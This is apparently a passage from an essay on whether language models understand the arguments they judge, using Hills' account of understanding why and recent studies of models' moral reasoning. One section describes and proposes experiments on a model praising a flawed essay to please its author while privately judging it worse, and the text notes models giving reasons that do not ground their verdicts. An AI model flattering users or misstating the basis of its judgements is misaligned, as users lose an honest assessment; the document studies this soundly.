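A more precise account of what might be missing comes from the philosophy of testimony, which studies what people can learn by taking someone's word. In *Cognitivism about Moral Judgement*, Hills (2015) gives the example of a seriously ill friend who asks you to help her kill herself. You ask your priest, whom you rightly trust, and he tells you what is right without saying why. You both now know the answer, but only he has responded to the reasons for it. If another friend asked you the same thing in slightly different circumstances, you would have to go back to the priest.

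Hills calls what you lack understanding why, and describes it as a set of six abilities that people have to a greater or lesser extent. In her notation, p is the verdict and q is the reason for it, while p′ and q′ are the verdict and the reason in a similar case. She is writing about moral verdicts, but the list also works for arguments. Let p be the verdict that the argument about AI systems that never forget fails, and q the reason that a backup disk never forgets and can't turn on anybody. For a similar case, take this argument:

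> Whatever learns from its mistakes could one day lie to its teachers. Some AI systems learn from their mistakes. So some AI systems could one day lie to their teachers.

This fails because a worm can learn from its mistakes and can't lie to anybody.

| Ability | A test for a model |
|---|---|
| Follow someone else's explanation of p | Read the objection about the disk and say which premise it refutes |
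| Explain p in one's own words | Say what is wrong with the argument without copying the objection |
| Get from q to p | Learn only the fact about the disk, and conclude that the argument fails |
| Get from q′ to p′ | Learn only the fact about the worm, and conclude that the second argument fails |
| Get from p to q | Learn only that the first argument fails, and find out why |
| Get from p′ to q′ | Do the same for the second argument |

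A good set of tests would also change the argument slightly so that the counterexample fails. If the first premise said "whatever never forgets and can carry out its own plans", the disk would no longer refute it, but a model that had merely learned to bring up disks would still mention one.

People can have some of these abilities without the others. Hills (2013), in *Moral Testimony*, recounts the philosopher Karen Jones's example of Peter, who is sincerely opposed to sexism but bad at recognising it. He spots blatant cases and can sometimes see the point when women explain a subtler one, but he can't apply what he has understood to new cases. Jones thinks Peter should take the women's word about what is sexist. Similarly, a model could see the point of some critiques it reads and still judge new arguments poorly.

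The Qwen model that justified its forecasts by calling a research idea "more recent" had nearly the opposite problem. At best, it could predict which idea would win but couldn't explain why.

For Hills, the ideal is to reach a verdict by using these abilities, not merely to have them. Claude Opus 4.6 fell short of this in *Tampered ML*, where it could often name the flaw in a design but didn't reliably base its choice on that flaw.

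Hills also says that people usually can't acquire understanding from testimony and have to develop the abilities through practice. But Hills is talking about bare verdicts, like the priest's, and reviews and critiques usually give reasons as well, so this doesn't clearly support the transmission version of the claim. A model in training also has to predict how each piece of reasoning continues, and the training algorithm corrects it when it is wrong, which is at least something like practice.

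### Would the six abilities be enough?

Functionalists hold that a mental state is whatever plays a certain role, no matter what it is made of. They could say that a model understands an argument if it has the abilities Hills describes and uses them to reach its verdict. Quattrociocchi and colleagues object that a model can defend a judgement only by producing further statistically plausible text. But people also defend their judgements by producing more sentences, and either defence should be judged by whether it answers the objections to the judgement.

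In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block described a harder case, an imaginary machine that holds intelligent conversations by looking up each reply in a database of every possible exchange. It would pass all the tests in the table, but few people would say it understood anything. Language models are not lookup tables, but the example shows that good answers are not quite enough for understanding. A functionalist can agree, because the role that matters includes what happens between reading the argument and giving the verdict.

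Researchers can partly observe this in models. Millière and Buckner describe a study that erased information about singular and plural from a model's internal states. The model then got worse at matching verbs to subjects, so it had been using that information. Someone could similarly find and erase a model's internal trace of the flaw in a bad argument. If the model then approved of the argument, its earlier verdict had depended on the flaw. If the verdict stayed the same, the model's explanation probably didn't give the real reason for it.

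A critic could accept a good result here and still say that a judge must care about the truth, or must be someone others can hold responsible. The second requirement is about the judge's standing. Journals can already rely on anonymous referees, whom an author can't question or blame, because an editor answers for the decision. An editor could also answer for a model's report, but should do so only after reading it carefully. Responsibility may also affect the quality of judgement, since people who expect blame may check their work more thoroughly. But then the critic is again predicting a difference in behaviour, and one could test for it by looking at how thoroughly models check their work.

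### Praising a bad argument

A model might understand why an argument fails and praise it anyway to please the user who wrote it. In *Beyond Verdicts*, Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar distinguish the ability to understand moral reasons from the ability to act on them, and say that models' moral understanding far exceeds their moral behaviour. There is probably a similar gap when models evaluate work, because developers train them partly on people's ratings and many people prefer praise.

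An experimenter can separate willingness from ability by keeping the work the same and changing what the user says about it. Suppose a model gives two essays marks out of ten, and one essay is sound while the other has a faulty step in its reasoning.

| What the user says | Sound essay | Flawed essay | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the author | 8 | 3 | 5 |
| "I wrote this and I'm proud of it" | 9 | 8 | 1 |

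The top row shows that the model can tell the essays apart, and the bottom row shows that its feedback to the author hardly reflects the difference. If the difference had been 1 in both rows, the problem would more likely be a lack of ability. In the second situation, the experimenter could also ask the model what mark a strict examiner would give. A model that praised the flawed essay but predicted a 3 would be withholding its assessment.

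A user's pride in her essay might also change the verdict for a better reason than flattery. If she is a logician, her confidence is some evidence that the essay is sound, and a model that raises its mark may be relying on that evidence. An experimenter can distinguish this from flattery by varying the user's expertise and her sensitivity to criticism separately. A model that trusts expertise should raise its mark more for an expert who doesn't mind criticism than for a beginner who would be crushed by it, while a model that flatters should do the opposite. Even reasonable trust is a fault if the user wanted an independent opinion, because the model then presents her own confidence as a second view.

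False praise makes a model a bad reviewer, but critics can't conclude from it that the model is unable to judge arguments. A user can partly remedy false praise by submitting the work without saying whose it is, but that wouldn't help if the model were unable to judge.

### Testing more than the verdict

Moral questions, like conceptual ones, have no agreed answer key, and researchers have begun to test models on more than their moral verdicts. Snoswell and colleagues surveyed 69 papers on the moral competence of language models. All but one tested verdicts, and 52 compared the models' answers with some reference standard. Only 27 assessed the quality of the reasoning, and three tested whether a model could tell when it needed more information. None investigated whether the reasons a model gave were the basis of its verdict.

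One proposal is to ask whether a model is reasonable, as people ask of one another when they disagree about morality. A reasonable judge stays within an acceptable range of verdicts, gives adequate reasons, treats similar cases alike and makes understandable mistakes. The last requirement matters even to someone who cares only about results, because people can guard against errors they can predict, while an otherwise excellent judge that sometimes fails bizarrely is hard to use safely.

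*Discerning What Matters* (Kilov, Hendy and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of this broader kind. Six models and some members of the public were asked to pick out the morally relevant features of a situation, weigh them, explain why they mattered, reach a conclusion, and say what else they would need to know. In each of two experiments, almost 600 other people compared the answers in pairs. The first experiment used 12 published cases, in which the writers had already selected the important details. The second used 12 new cases, with the morally loaded language removed and the relevant facts mixed with irrelevant ones.

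The results for picking out relevant features can be converted into how often readers would prefer a model's answer to a member of the public's:

| Model | Published cases | New cases |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 58% | No clear difference |
| GPT-o1 | 56% | No clear difference |
| DeepSeek V3 | 54% | 47% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 53% | 41% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | No clear difference | 45% |
| Llama 3.3 | No clear difference | No clear difference |

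The models lost their advantage when they had to find the relevant facts themselves. On the new cases, though, none was clearly worse than the public at giving reasons or reaching a conclusion. If this pattern carries over to arguments, a model that does well on short, tidy critiques might still struggle to find the one doubtful assumption in a long paper.

The comparison has several weaknesses. The models are old, and the researchers compared each model's first answer with the human answer they had picked as the best of several. Different people wrote the human answers in the two experiments, so some of the change may be due to better human writers.

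The new cases also included answers by professional moral philosophers, and readers did not clearly prefer these to the public's on any of the five tasks. Perhaps training in philosophy doesn't help with everyday dilemmas. Or perhaps moral reasoning is one of Nguyen's cognitive islands, where it takes an expert to recognise an expert, and the readers, who were also members of the public, missed what was better about the philosophers' answers. They could have missed the same thing in the models' answers. Having philosophers mark all the answers without knowing who or what wrote them would help show which explanation is right.
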